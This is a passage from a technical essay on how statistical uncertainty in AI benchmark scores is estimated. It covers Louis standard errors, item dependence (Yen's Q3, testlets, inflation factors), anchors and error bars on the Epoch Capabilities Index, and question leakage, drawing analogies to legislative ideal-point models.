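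The mean-field approximation's tendency to understate uncertainty is unlikely to be the main cause here, although *Bend to Mend* (2025) describes it as a well-documented weakness of variational methods that can leave intervals with too little coverage. With about 400 legislators voting on each bill, uncertainty about the bills adds very little to the error in one legislator's position relative to the others. The bootstrap, which measures the spread of refitted estimates and does not use the width of the mean-field distribution, also gave the same standard errors as Louis' method.

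A more likely cause is that the Bayesian priors fix the scale's location only loosely. Unless the analyst re-centres each posterior draw, the standard deviations include shifts of the whole chamber. Re-centring made a large difference in Lewis and Poole's comparison for the 105th Senate. A shared shift adds the same variance to every legislator's estimate, so it makes the largest relative difference for legislators whose own error is smallest. In Seo and colleagues' data, those legislators are near the centre, where the gap was also clearest. Re-centring the posterior draws from that study would be an easy test of this explanation.

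### A simulation for benchmark-sized tables

A test for AI evaluations should use 20, 50, 100 and 200 systems, plus several sizes between 20 and 50, where the standard errors can change abruptly. The number of items should range from about 40, as in a small cyber benchmark, to 2,000. The distribution of abilities should have a long tail of weak systems, and some simulated tables should include a system that gets nearly everything right. The slopes should be positive, for example with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Fitting each table twice, once with the item distribution centred on zero and once with its centre estimated, would show how much Seo and colleagues' choice for roll calls matters on a benchmark.

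Each setting needs about 1,000 simulated tables. The main results should be the coverage of the 95% intervals for each system's score and for the gap between the top two systems, since an average over all systems could hide poor coverage for the most capable ones. The analyst also has to state the scale of the scores and convert the standard errors to it. For example, if the scores are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the intervals should describe the standardised scores.

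The comparison should include the published Louis formula, the version without the weights, the exact curvature, and the actual spread of the estimates over the simulated tables. The exact curvature is practical to compute because the likelihood is a product of one integral per item, each over only an intercept and a slope. A grid of 40 by 40 points for each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 items, with 134 systems, requires about 107 million evaluations of the logistic curve, which a laptop can do in seconds.

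If intervals based on the exact curvature had the right coverage and the published ones did not, the mean-field approximation would be the cause. If both had the wrong coverage, the likely causes would be too few items for the normal approximation or a poor choice of item distribution, and a more accurate version of Louis' method would not help.

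## What happens when benchmark items are not independent

Even a Louis standard error computed from the exact curvature relies on local independence, which benchmark items often violate. A system may find all the questions about one passage easy, or all of them hard, and the same can happen with problems built from one template or items that share a topic or answer format. A second answer from such a group partly repeats the information in the first, but the model treats it as entirely new.

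### The inflation factor

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that separates two reasons why answers to items j and k are correlated across systems:

Cov(y_j, y_k) = Cov(p_j, p_k) + E[Cov(y_j, y_k | θ)].

The first term arises because more capable systems do better on both items. The second is the correlation that remains among systems of equal ability, which is zero under local independence.

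This second term affects the standard error through the gradient. For one system, let e_j = y_j − p_j be the residual on item j, meaning the answer minus its predicted probability. The gradient is Σ_j β_j e_j, and its variance is

Σ_j β_j² p_j(1 − p_j) + Σ_{j≠k} β_j β_k Cov(e_j, e_k).

The first sum is the information that the model counts. The second is missing from the Louis standard error. Suppose that J items each carry information I₁ and fall into groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between residuals in the same group and none between groups. Each item then has m − 1 partners, so the variance of the gradient is

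J I₁ × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The curvature is still J I₁. Putting both into the sandwich formula gives the ability estimate a variance of [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/(J I₁), so dependence multiplies the variance by the factor in brackets. The same correction applies to repeated attempts at one question. Survey statisticians call it the design effect, and *GYROval* credits it to Leslie Kish.

In the 400-item test, each item has α = −1 and β = 2, and the ability estimate for a system of ability 1 has a standard error of 0.056. If the items form 40 groups of 10 with a residual correlation of 0.2, the inflation factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error rises to 0.056 × √2.8, or about 0.094, as if the test had 143 independent items. A 95% interval computed with the uncorrected 0.056 would contain the true ability about 76% of the time.

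The value of 0.2 is illustrative and represents fairly strong dependence. It would arise if each group shifted the system's log-odds of success by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.2. A system that normally succeeds 73% of the time would then succeed about 90% of the time on a group with a shift one standard deviation above average, and about 45% of the time on a group with a shift one standard deviation below.

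If all the questions about one passage are hard, every system does worse on them. The 2PL model allows for this shared difficulty through its intercepts, but clustered standard errors on plain accuracy include it. The ninefold increase in variance that Miller found on DROP therefore probably overstates the correction that a 2PL ability estimate would need.

Shared difficulty still matters when few systems have taken the test. In the earlier example of four systems and 100 items with unseen intercepts, each system had a standard error of 0.103, assuming the intercepts vary independently. If the intercepts were identical within groups of ten, the standard error would be about 0.127, because ten passages are much more likely than 100 separate questions to be unusually hard on average. As before, the extra error cancels out of the differences between systems.

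### Why a matching bootstrap proves nothing here

Seo and colleagues found that Louis and bootstrap standard errors match, but this is not evidence that the items are independent. Their bootstrap simulates each answer separately, so the covariances in the second sum are zero in the simulated tables. With the 40 groups of 10, both methods would give a standard error of about 0.056.

A bootstrap can also show what the residuals would look like if the items were independent. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used one this way in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, a study of rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a language model's answer to a prompt. The respondents are 48 answers to the same prompt, and the items are the criteria that each answer meets or fails. They simulated ten tables from each fitted model, refitted the model to each table, and compared the residual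 correlations with those in the real data. This comparison requires a measure of dependence between two items, and educational testers have used one since the 1980s.

### Yen's Q3 and testlets

In 1984 the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed a statistic called Q3, which is the correlation across respondents between two items' residuals from a fitted item response model. A large positive Q3 means that respondents who do better than the model predicts on one item also tend to do so on the other.

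Q3 averages below zero even when the items are independent. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes Yen's approximation for its expected value, −1/(J − 1) for a test of J items. The manual for Winsteps' *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items* therefore suggests adding 1/(J − 1) to Q3. Many analysts instead subtract the average Q3 of all item pairs, which gives an adjusted Q3.

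Researchers agree less about how large a Q3 is too large. In *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) found no well-documented thresholds, only arbitrary rules of thumb. Values as high as 0.26 did not count as a violation in the chiropractors' survey, while other researchers use cut-offs of 0.2 or 0.3 for the adjusted version of Q3. Christensen and colleagues also warn that ignoring dependence can make a test look more reliable than it is.

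When test designers know which items belong together, they can include the group in the model. A group of items that follow the same prompt is called a testlet. *A Model Evaluation When Associations Exists Across Testlets* explains that such items add an unintended dimension to the test, and that the designer's task is to handle the dependence rather than to eliminate it. The standard reference is Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, in *Testlet Response Theory and Its Applications*. In a testlet version of the 2PL model, the log-odds that system i succeeds on item j in group g are

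α_j + β_j θ_i + u_ig,

where u_ig is a random term for how well group g suits system i. All the items in the group share it.

In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to 17 language models that graded school pupils' and students' science answers. Each item was one answer to grade, and answers to the same question formed a testlet. Cong and colleagues gave every item the same slope because they had too many items to estimate a slope for each.

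They then split the answers in half at random and estimated the graders' abilities from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.996 and 0.994 on their two data sets. But they split the answers within each question, so both halves covered the same questions. If a grader is especially good at a particular question, any part of that strength that the testlet term misses raises its estimated ability in both halves. They would have to put whole questions in one half or the other to test how well the abilities carry over to new questions.

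### Why the average residual correlation is close to zero

Items can be dependent even when Q3 averages close to zero over all pairs. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports averages between 0.002 and 0.011 for five benchmarks, using between 3,467 and 4,680 systems for each, and concludes from them that local independence holds reasonably well.

Even with an average correlation this small, the model's standard error can be much too low. In the 400-item example, each item has 9 other items in its group and 390 outside it. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.2 × 9/399, or 0.0045, yet the standard error should be 67% larger than the model's. The inflation factor depends on the average correlation multiplied by the number of items, so a long test needs a far smaller average correlation than a short one to keep the model's standard error close to correct.

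There is a deeper problem with using fitted residuals. The maximum likelihood estimate of a system's ability is the value at which

Σ_j β_j e_j = 0.

Squaring this sum and separating the squares from the products gives

Σ_{j≠k} β_j β_k e_j e_k = −Σ_j β_j² e_j².

There are J(J − 1) products on the left and J squares on the right. The average product of two different weighted residuals is therefore always −1/(J − 1) times the average square, however dependent the items are. This is Yen's expected value, so an average close to zero is no evidence of independence. If some pairs have strongly positive correlations, the others must be slightly negative to keep the average the same.

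In the 400-item example, estimating ability from the same answers changes the correlations as follows:

| Pairs of items | True residual correlation | Correlation after fitting ability |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| Different groups | 0 | −0.007 |
| All pairs | 0.0045 | −0.0025 |

The last figure is −1/399, exactly what independent items would give. The dependence still shows in the first two rows, which differ by 0.201.

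The average can differ a little from −1/(J − 1) if the analyst weights all pairs equally regardless of slope, or estimates ability with a prior or from other items. Yazdani and colleagues estimated each answer's quality without the two criteria under test. They point out that error in this estimate raises the residual correlation because it enters both residuals. Small positive averages, such as those in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, may partly reflect such choices.

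### The Omni-MATH estimate

An informal analysis from July 2026 tried to measure how quickly extra questions lose their value. The author fitted a 2PL model to about 1,000 questions from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level maths problems, using the answers of 70 systems. If every pair of items has the same residual correlation ρ, then n items are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The author plotted the inflation factor against the number of items, found roughly a straight line, and took its slope of about 0.0008 as the estimate of ρ. That would cap the benchmark at about 1,260 effective items, however many questions its makers added. The existing 1,000 questions would be worth about 560, and the standard error would be a third larger than the model's.

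The author reports that successive versions of the calculation gave 0.0019, 0.0013 and 0.0008, and that the noise in estimates from random subsets of 200 questions was about as large as the estimates themselves. Sampling more questions could not fully fix this without more systems. The derivation also assumes that every item carries the same information, which the author calls completely false, and that correlations across different systems can substitute for correlations across repeated runs of one system.

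The zero-sum property raises a more basic objection. The author estimated abilities from the same questions, so the average correlation would be about −0.001 even if the questions were independent. The correction for this is larger than the final estimate. The author used posterior means instead of maximum likelihood, but this makes little difference with 1,000 questions.

The cap also assumes a weak correlation between every pair of questions, including those not yet written, which is the one kind of dependence that fitted residuals can't reveal. Such a correlation would arise if something raised or lowered a system's chances on all questions at once, but the model would give that system a higher or lower ability, leaving no residual correlation. If the dependence instead comes from groups of questions, the same average correlation doesn't imply a cap. A hundred groups of ten questions,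 with a correlation of 0.088 within each group, would also average 0.0008 across all pairs, but questions from new groups would keep adding information at the same rate.

The estimate therefore does not show that Omni-MATH has a ceiling, or that its questions are nearly independent. Measuring a shift common to all questions requires evidence from outside the table, such as more runs with a different prompt or set of tools.

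### What residuals can show

Residuals show whether pairs of items in a known group are more strongly correlated than other pairs. The 400-item example has 1,800 pairs within groups. If the items were independent, the average product of two standardised residuals over those pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.024 for a single system and about 0.005 for 20 unrelated systems. A correlation of 0.2 would be obvious, and even one of 0.02 would probably be visible with 20 systems.

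Finding unknown groups is much harder. With 20 systems, the Q3 of a single pair varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a true value of 0.2 would not stand out among the test's 79,800 pairs. The analyst needs hundreds or thousands of systems, or another reason to suspect particular pairs.

Some pairs of items can be strongly dependent even when the average Q3 is close to the value expected under independence. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* describes a 55-item questionnaire on daily functioning for women with breast cancer. Its average Q3 was −0.016, compared with an expected −0.019, but two items about numbness, one at rest and one during activity, had an adjusted Q3 of 0.703.

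Yazdani and colleagues found the same contrast by comparing criteria with similar and dissimilar wording. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, 18.5% had a residual correlation above the positive threshold, compared with 11.2% in their simulated independent tables. Among the least similar pairs, the share was 3.7% in both. This excess dependence is not visible in the average residual correlation over all pairs, which was 0.045, below the 0.061 in the simulated tables.

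*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* also reports the share of item pairs with an adjusted Q3 above 0.20, which is about 1% on most of the benchmarks, and treats these pairs as a small exception. With thousands of systems, few of these pairs can be due to chance, and on a long test 1% of pairs is enough for each item to be correlated with many others. The last column below estimates the inflation factor if those pairs have a correlation of exactly 0.2, all others have zero, and every item carries the same information.

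| Benchmark | Items | Pairs above 0.20 | Such partners per item | Rough inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 1.0% | 56 | 12 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 2.1% | 13 | 3.6 |
| ARC | 839 | 1.1% | 9 | 2.8 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.8% | 8 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.2% | 3 | 1.5 |

Truly negative correlations elsewhere would lower these factors, so the factors are not measurements. But the figures are compatible with standard errors that are far too small, even on benchmarks where the average correlation is close to zero.

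### Items that share a correct answer

The groups may also differ from the topics a benchmark's makers intended. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for groups in the answers of 1,348 systems to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their latent space model places every system and item on a two-dimensional map. The log-odds of success are the system's overall level plus the item's easiness, minus the distance between the two on the map. Items close together therefore suit the same systems.

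Nearby items often had the same correct answer. Luo and colleagues took each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and measured how many shared its answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means all of them. The result was 0.96 for yes-or-no items, 0.89 for true-or-false items and 0.37 for items answered with a letter.

Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, is an extreme example. One system got all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" right and all 128 whose correct answer was "No" wrong. Another did the reverse. A system that always gave the same answer would produce this pattern, although the records don't include what the systems answered. The 2PL model would treat each system's 250 results as separate pieces of evidence about its ability.

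This kind of dependence affects the total score less than a shared passage would, because a preference for "Yes" helps on some items and hurts on others. The two effects nearly cancel when the answer key is balanced, but less so on BBH's navigation task, where 145 answers are "No" and 105 are "Yes", so a system that always answered "No" would score 58%.

Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each system does on items that share a correct answer. They compared rankings with and without this term, holding all other estimates fixed. A fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 items correctly and a Llama system trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answered 3,239, a difference of 14, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. Removing the term moved the Phi system from 396th to 814th and the Llama system from 344th to 97th. The median change in rank across all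 systems was 61 places.

These large rank changes mainly show how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each kind of answer. Adding 1 to all of a system's answer effects and subtracting 1 from its overall level would leave every probability unchanged, so an analyst has to decide where zero is. Luo and colleagues make each system's effects average zero over 41 answer categories, weighted equally. Seventeen of these categories are numbers from one counting task, so that task gets 41% of the weight although its 250 items are only 4% of the total. If they had averaged over items instead, removing the term would not have changed any ranks. When they let the answer effects differ between tasks, the median movement fell to 22 places.

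The grouping itself is stronger evidence of dependence, and its strength varies with the scoring method. Luo and colleagues tested 18 systems on 2,399 items from four benchmarks, keeping the prompt the same. Items grouped more strongly by correct answer when the researchers scored the probability of the option's letter rather than its full text. A simple bias toward certain letters can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers reassigned the letters, systems chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time.

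The leftover correlations that Hardy and colleagues found on the Open LLM Leaderboard also link items from different benchmarks. When they shuffled which items belonged to which benchmark, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Grouping items by benchmark would therefore miss some of this dependence.

### Linked votes and party pressure

Legislatures have similar problems, such as the abortion-funding amendments that Poole and Rosenthal expected to be linked. Even a single long series of linked votes can have a large effect. For groups of different sizes m_g and correlations ρ_g, the inflation factor is

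1 + Σ_g m_g(m_g − 1)ρ_g / J.

Suppose that 50 of 500 equally informative votes are amendments to one bill, with a residual correlation of 0.5 between each pair, and the other 450 are independent. The variance should then be 1 + 50 × 49 × 0.5/500 = 3.45 times the model's, so dependence among a tenth of the votes is enough to make the correct standard error 86% larger than the model's.

Party pressure, which Clinton and colleagues detected in the 105th Senate, can be harder to see. If a party pushes its members in the same direction on many votes, their estimated ideal points become more extreme. Suppose 400 votes all have slopes of 2 and a centrist senator votes each way about half the time. Pressure that adds 1 to the log-odds of the party's side on a third of the votes would move that senator's estimated ideal point by about 0.17, but the Louis standard error would be only about 0.05. Resampling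 whole groups of votes would not reveal the shift either, because every resample would include the pressure.

Clinton and colleagues could detect party pressure because they had lopsided votes to compare with. When a tool, prompt or answer format affects a system across a whole benchmark, AI evaluators need a similar comparison from outside the benchmark.

### Choosing a remedy

Evaluators can reduce the dependence before running the test by including fewer similar items. In the 400-item example, with a residual correlation of 0.2 within groups, the number of groups matters more than the number of items:

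| Test | Items | Effective items | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 groups of 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.178 |
| 40 groups of 5 | 200 | 111 | 0.107 |
| 40 groups of 10 | 400 | 143 | 0.094 |
| 40 groups of 20 | 800 | 167 | 0.087 |
| 80 groups of 10 | 800 | 286 | 0.067 |

Dropping half the items from every group halves the cost and raises the standard error only from 0.094 to 0.107. Doubling the number of groups reduces the standard error by almost 30%, while doubling their size reduces it very little. Forty groups, however large they are, can't give more precision than 200 independent items.

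Adaptive tests have a similar advantage because they give each system only a small selection of items from a large bank. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses about 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items per system. If 1% of pairs have a correlation of 0.2 and the selection is close to random, the inflation factor is only about 1.08. It would be higher if the most informative items tend to resemble one another.

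For existing data, clustered errors correct the standard error without changing the ability estimate. A model with group effects also changes the estimate, because it gives less weight to answers that repeat one another. In the example of 50 linked votes, the ordinary estimate gives those votes a tenth of the total weight, and its correct standard error is 86% larger than the one calculated by assuming independence. A model with the right group effects would count the 50 votes as about two independent ones, and its standard error would be only about 5% larger than that. Dropping 48 of the linked votes would do almost as well. With equal groups of equally informative items, this advantage mostly disappears, because every group already has the same weight.

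Group effects fit into Louis' method the same way as the earlier terms for repeated attempts. Here one answer per item is enough to estimate their size, as long as each group contains several items. But the mean-field approximation could again distort the standard errors, because it treats the group effects as independent of the other unseen quantities.

A single variance for all the group effects fits badly when some groups are much more repetitive than others, while clustered errors need many groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* recommends comparing the two approaches on held-out data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulates benchmarks in which each task has its own success rate, which varies around the system's overall rate. It singles out a Bayesian model with these task effects from the interval methods it compares.

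Both approaches require a choice of groups, and a correlation alone does not determine which groups to use. *GYROval* cites work by Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how the data were sampled. If the evaluator cares only about the same 40 passages, with new questions about each, the passages' effects are part of what the score measures, and the larger standard error would overstate the uncertainty.

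Dependence due to answer format is often easier to reduce at the source, by balancing the answer key and scoring the text of the options instead of their letters. Adjusting the scores afterwards may not have the same effect. When Luo and colleagues added letter effects to the letter-scored data and removed them from the scores, the rank correlation with the text-scored results fell from 0.98 to 0.88 across 17 systems.

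## What a score means when the set of systems changes

When developers release new systems, evaluators add them to the leaderboard and refit the statistical model. The scores of old systems can then change even though their answers haven't. Better standard errors can account for some of these changes. Other changes put the old and new scores on different scales, and evaluators need new data to connect them.

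### Why old scores move

The scale may depend on which systems are in the table. Suppose 20 systems have abilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one of them has a score of 1. Five new systems are added, each with an ability of 2 on the same scale. The 25 systems have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If the analyst standardises the scores again, the old system drops from 1 to (1 − 0.4)/1.2 = 0.5, although it is as capable as before. Its standard error also shrinks by a sixth, but only because the scale has changed.

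Analysts can instead use the items to fix the scale, for example by making the average intercept zero, as Takayama and Shimizu do in some of their simulations, but then adding harder questions moves the zero.

Adding new systems also changes the estimated item parameters. On a test of 400 questions, all with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a system that gets 60% of the first half and 80% of the second half right has a score of 0.85. If later releases change the estimated slopes to 1.25 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, the same answers give a score of 0.70. This drop of 0.15 is larger than the original standard error of about 0.11.

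Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have moved in this way. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for it and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Astra to 169 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

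Epoch AI fits all its data together and warns that a system's score may shift slightly even when the system has no new results. Part of Astra's rise may also come from the switch to a Bayesian model in November. Bogaart and colleagues say this switch moved the scores of systems stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

The June scores rose by similar amounts, so the gap between the two systems hardly changed. A change in the scale's unit could produce this pattern. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new results shrank the estimated distance between those two by about 5%, every other distance would look about 5% longer, and scores of 161 and 160 would become 162.6 and 161.5. New results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro could also have raised both scores.

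### Anchors and the error of a difference

Systems with fixed scores are called anchors. If a is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and b is GPT-5, the index score of system i is

s_i = 130 + 20t_i, where t_i = (θ_i − θ_a)/(θ_b − θ_a).

Here t is 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 for GPT-5 and 2 for a system that scores 170. Let e_i, e_a and e_b be the errors in the three underlying estimates, expressed in index points. The error in the index score is then approximately

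e_i − (1 − t_i)e_a − t_i e_b.

For either anchor this expression is zero, however few results the anchor has. The anchors' own errors pass into everyone else's scores. If the underlying errors are independent and each has a standard error of 1 point, the published standard errors depend heavily on a system's distance from the anchors:

| Index score | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 140 | 1.22 |
| 150 (a system other than GPT-5) | 1.41 |
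| 160 | 1.87 |
| 170 | 2.45 |
| 180 | 3.08 |

New frontier systems score further and further from the anchors, so their intervals would widen even if evaluators measured each system as well as the last. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, and 6.4 points wide for Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Distance from the anchors can explain only part of that difference. The formula predicts that Fable 5's interval would be about 1.4 times as wide as GPT-5.1's, but it was 2.8 times as wide.

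Comparing two systems requires their covariance. Take two systems at 174 and 169, again with independent underlying errors of 1 point. Their values of t are 2.2 and 1.95, and their variances are

1 + 1.2² + 2.2² = 7.28

1 + 0.95² + 1.95² = 5.71.

The same anchor errors affect both scores, which gives a covariance of

1.2 × 0.95 + 2.2 × 1.95 = 5.43.

The variance of the gap is therefore 7.28 + 5.71 − 2 × 5.43, or about 2.13, and its standard error is 1.46. A reader who saw only the two error bars of 2.70 and 2.39 and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 3.60, so the five-point gap would look like 1.4 standard errors instead of 3.4.

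Moving an anchor would change the error bars without any new data. If GPT-5 and the system at 169 anchored the scale, the standard error of the system at 174 would fall from 2.70 to 1.63. Shifting and stretching the scale doesn't change the order of two systems, so a leaderboard can publish the probability that one is ahead of the other, and that probability won't depend on the anchors.

### Whether 174 is clearly above 169

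Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record of 174 on the index. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Bogaart and colleagues reported both scores without intervals.

Epoch AI rescales each posterior draw so that the two anchors have their assigned scores. A system's published score is the mean of its rescaled draws, and its 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile.

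The data are overall benchmark scores, so the uncertainty comes from how widely systems scatter around each benchmark's curve. If μ is the score the curve predicts, the observed score has a standard deviation of

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ_b is a noise level estimated separately for each benchmark. The number of questions doesn't enter the formula. The model also treats a system's results on different benchmarks as independent once its capability is known. Two similar maths benchmarks therefore count as two separate pieces of evidence, which can make the intervals too narrow for the same reason as related items in a 2PL model.

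The September data came from the older version of the index, which used a bootstrap, but they give a rough idea of the uncertainty at the frontier. Fable 5's interval was about ±3.2 points. At that width, Fable 5.2's interval would run from 170.8 to 177.2 and Astra's from 165.8 to 172.2. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the two systems could be equal. If their errors were independent, the gap would be 5 ± 4.5 points at 90% confidence and 5 ± 5.4 at 95%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be 5 ± 3.2 at 90% and 5 ± 3.8 at 95%.

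The new version allows a better estimate because it gives probabilities for pairs of systems. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. If the posterior is roughly normal, the 99% figure implies that Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is 2.3 times its standard deviation. Fable 5.1 was at 166 in October, so that lead was probably between two and four points, and its standard deviation at most about 1.7. A five-point gap measured with the same precision would be at least 2.9 standard deviations.

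Fable 5.2's lead is therefore very probably larger than the statistical error, if it had about as many results as Fable 5.1. It may have had fewer, because it had been out for only two days.

The lead also depends on how Epoch AI treats nearly perfect scores. Tim H points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that this treatment affects the results. The index uses a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9%. In a beta model, an observed score x enters the gradient only through its log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)). This is 4.6 for 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%, and it has no upper limit. The choice of cut-off therefore affects how strongly a perfect score pulls a system upwards. A 2PL model of single answers doesn't need a cut-off, because its gradient contains y − p, which can't exceed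 1.

A system can also have a clear lead on the overall index but trail in a particular field. Shortly after Astra's release, Lee found that Astra led Fable 5.1 on the maths version of the index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

### How legislatures handle turnover

Political scientists have a similar problem when they compare legislators from different decades. A vote in 1960 and a vote in 2020 are different items, and hardly any member of Congress cast both. The usual solution uses members who served in several sessions. If a senator's ideal point stays the same, their votes connect the bills of one Congress to those of the next, and overlapping careers connect the whole period.

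Senators can change their minds, though. In the 1990s Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed DW-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE in which each member's position can move along a straight line over time. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo for the U.S. Supreme Court, 1953–1999*, used a more flexible model for judges. Each judge's ideal point in term t comes from a normal distribution centred on the previous term's position:

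θ_it ~ N(θ_i,t−1, Δ).

The variance Δ controls how closely the model ties a judge's position in one term to their position in the next. If Δ is 0.1, a judge's position typically changes by about 0.32 per term. As Δ approaches zero, each judge's position becomes fixed across terms, and if Δ is very large, a judge's positions in different terms are barely connected.

Neither approach can detect a change that everyone makes together, because the votes would look the same if all the members and the new bills moved to the right by the same amount. Bailey (2007), in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions for the Court, Congress, and Presidency*, added evidence about the items. Sometimes presidents and members of Congress take public positions on Supreme Court cases, or judges say whether they agree with decisions made before they joined the court. These statements act as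 extra votes that connect people who never voted together. Bailey also used the content of related cases to restrict where the cases' midpoints could lie relative to one another.

### Frozen systems as a bridge

An AI system with fixed weights is a better bridge than a senator because evaluators can run it on new questions years later, and its ability will be the same if they keep the prompt, tools and settings unchanged. This works best for systems with downloadable weights, because the developer of a closed system can update it under the same name or withdraw it. Evaluators cannot run a withdrawn system on new benchmarks.

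Suppose an old and a new leaderboard share ten frozen systems, each with a standard error of 0.06 on both scales. The average difference between the two sets of scores estimates how far the zero has moved, with a standard error of 0.06 × √2/√10 = 0.027. If the unit may have changed too, the error grows with distance from the linking systems. For a system d units from their average it is approximately

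0.027 × √(1 + d²/s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the linking systems' abilities. With s = 0.5, a frontier system 1.5 units above the average has a linking error of 0.085, which is larger than its own standard error. The covariance matrix from a joint fit of both tables would include this error. A few recent systems near the frontier make better links than many old ones.

Versions of the index that use different benchmarks need the same kind of link. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a version that combines internal and public benchmarks. A score of 160 on one version may not mean the same as 160 on another, even if both use the same formula.

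Models with drifting positions suit a product that its developer keeps updating, or a family of systems in which each release builds on the last. They would allow changes that can't happen in a frozen system. They could also understate a sudden improvement within a family, as could a prior based on the developer's earlier systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the framework behind the index, makes no assumption about how capabilities change over time and uses its scores to look for rapid accelerations.

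### Leaked questions

The closest counterpart to Bailey's judges is a new system answering an old question. AI evaluators are worse off here, because the question may be easier for the new system than it was for older ones. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later systems, but not in that of systems whose weights were already fixed. Educational testers call a change in an item's parameters over time "item drift."

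In the earlier example of 400 items with α = −1 and β = 2, an old system with an ability of 1 gets 73.1% of the items right. A new system has the same ability, but 20% of the items have leaked and it always gets those right. It therefore gets 78.5% right overall, and the model estimates its ability as 1.15. The error of 0.15 is about two and a half times the standard error. Adding more items with the same rate of leakage would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

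No standard error computed from this table can account for the leak, not even one from a sandwich estimator clustered by question, because the leak raises the average score instead of adding variation around it. Evaluators need to run both systems on questions that neither could have seen. If the new system leads on the old questions but not on the fresh ones, leakage is a likely reason.

Even this comparison needs many questions. With 400 old questions and 400 fresh ones, the standard error of the difference between the two leads is about 0.115, so a leak of this size would often go unnoticed. With 1,600 of each, the standard error would be about 0.057, and the leak would usually be detectable.

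Developers can also train a system for a particular style of benchmark without using its questions. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight systems do this more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those systems are behind the closed frontier. Fresh questions would reveal this kind of preparation only if they came from a different kind of test.

### Missing results

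LiveCodeBench's older systems have no results on its newest problems. The likelihood can leave out these empty cells if the reason they are empty is unrelated to how the system would have answered, given its ability and the item parameters. A system's release date satisfies this condition. The older systems then have larger standard errors because there is less information about them. If the problems are similar, a system with results on 713 of the 1,055 problems has a standard error about 22% larger than it would with results on all of them.

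But evaluators would also need the results missing from the empty cells to detect a leak. If new systems do worse on the latest 175 problems than on the earlier ones, the latest problems may be harder, or the earlier ones may have leaked. Evaluators could distinguish these explanations using an old system's results on both groups of problems, provided both groups were published after its training ended. Running a few frozen systems on the latest 175 problems would fill those cells.

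Gaps are more common in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In an informal 2026 rebuild of the index with a larger set of benchmarks, only 6% of the cells in the table had results. Several old question-answering benchmarks had no results from systems released after mid-2024. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can still compare two systems that share no benchmark by linking them through other systems with overlapping benchmarks, but each link adds error. In a chain of five independent comparisons, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, the gap between the first system and the last has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The posterior accounts for this added error as long as the curves are right.

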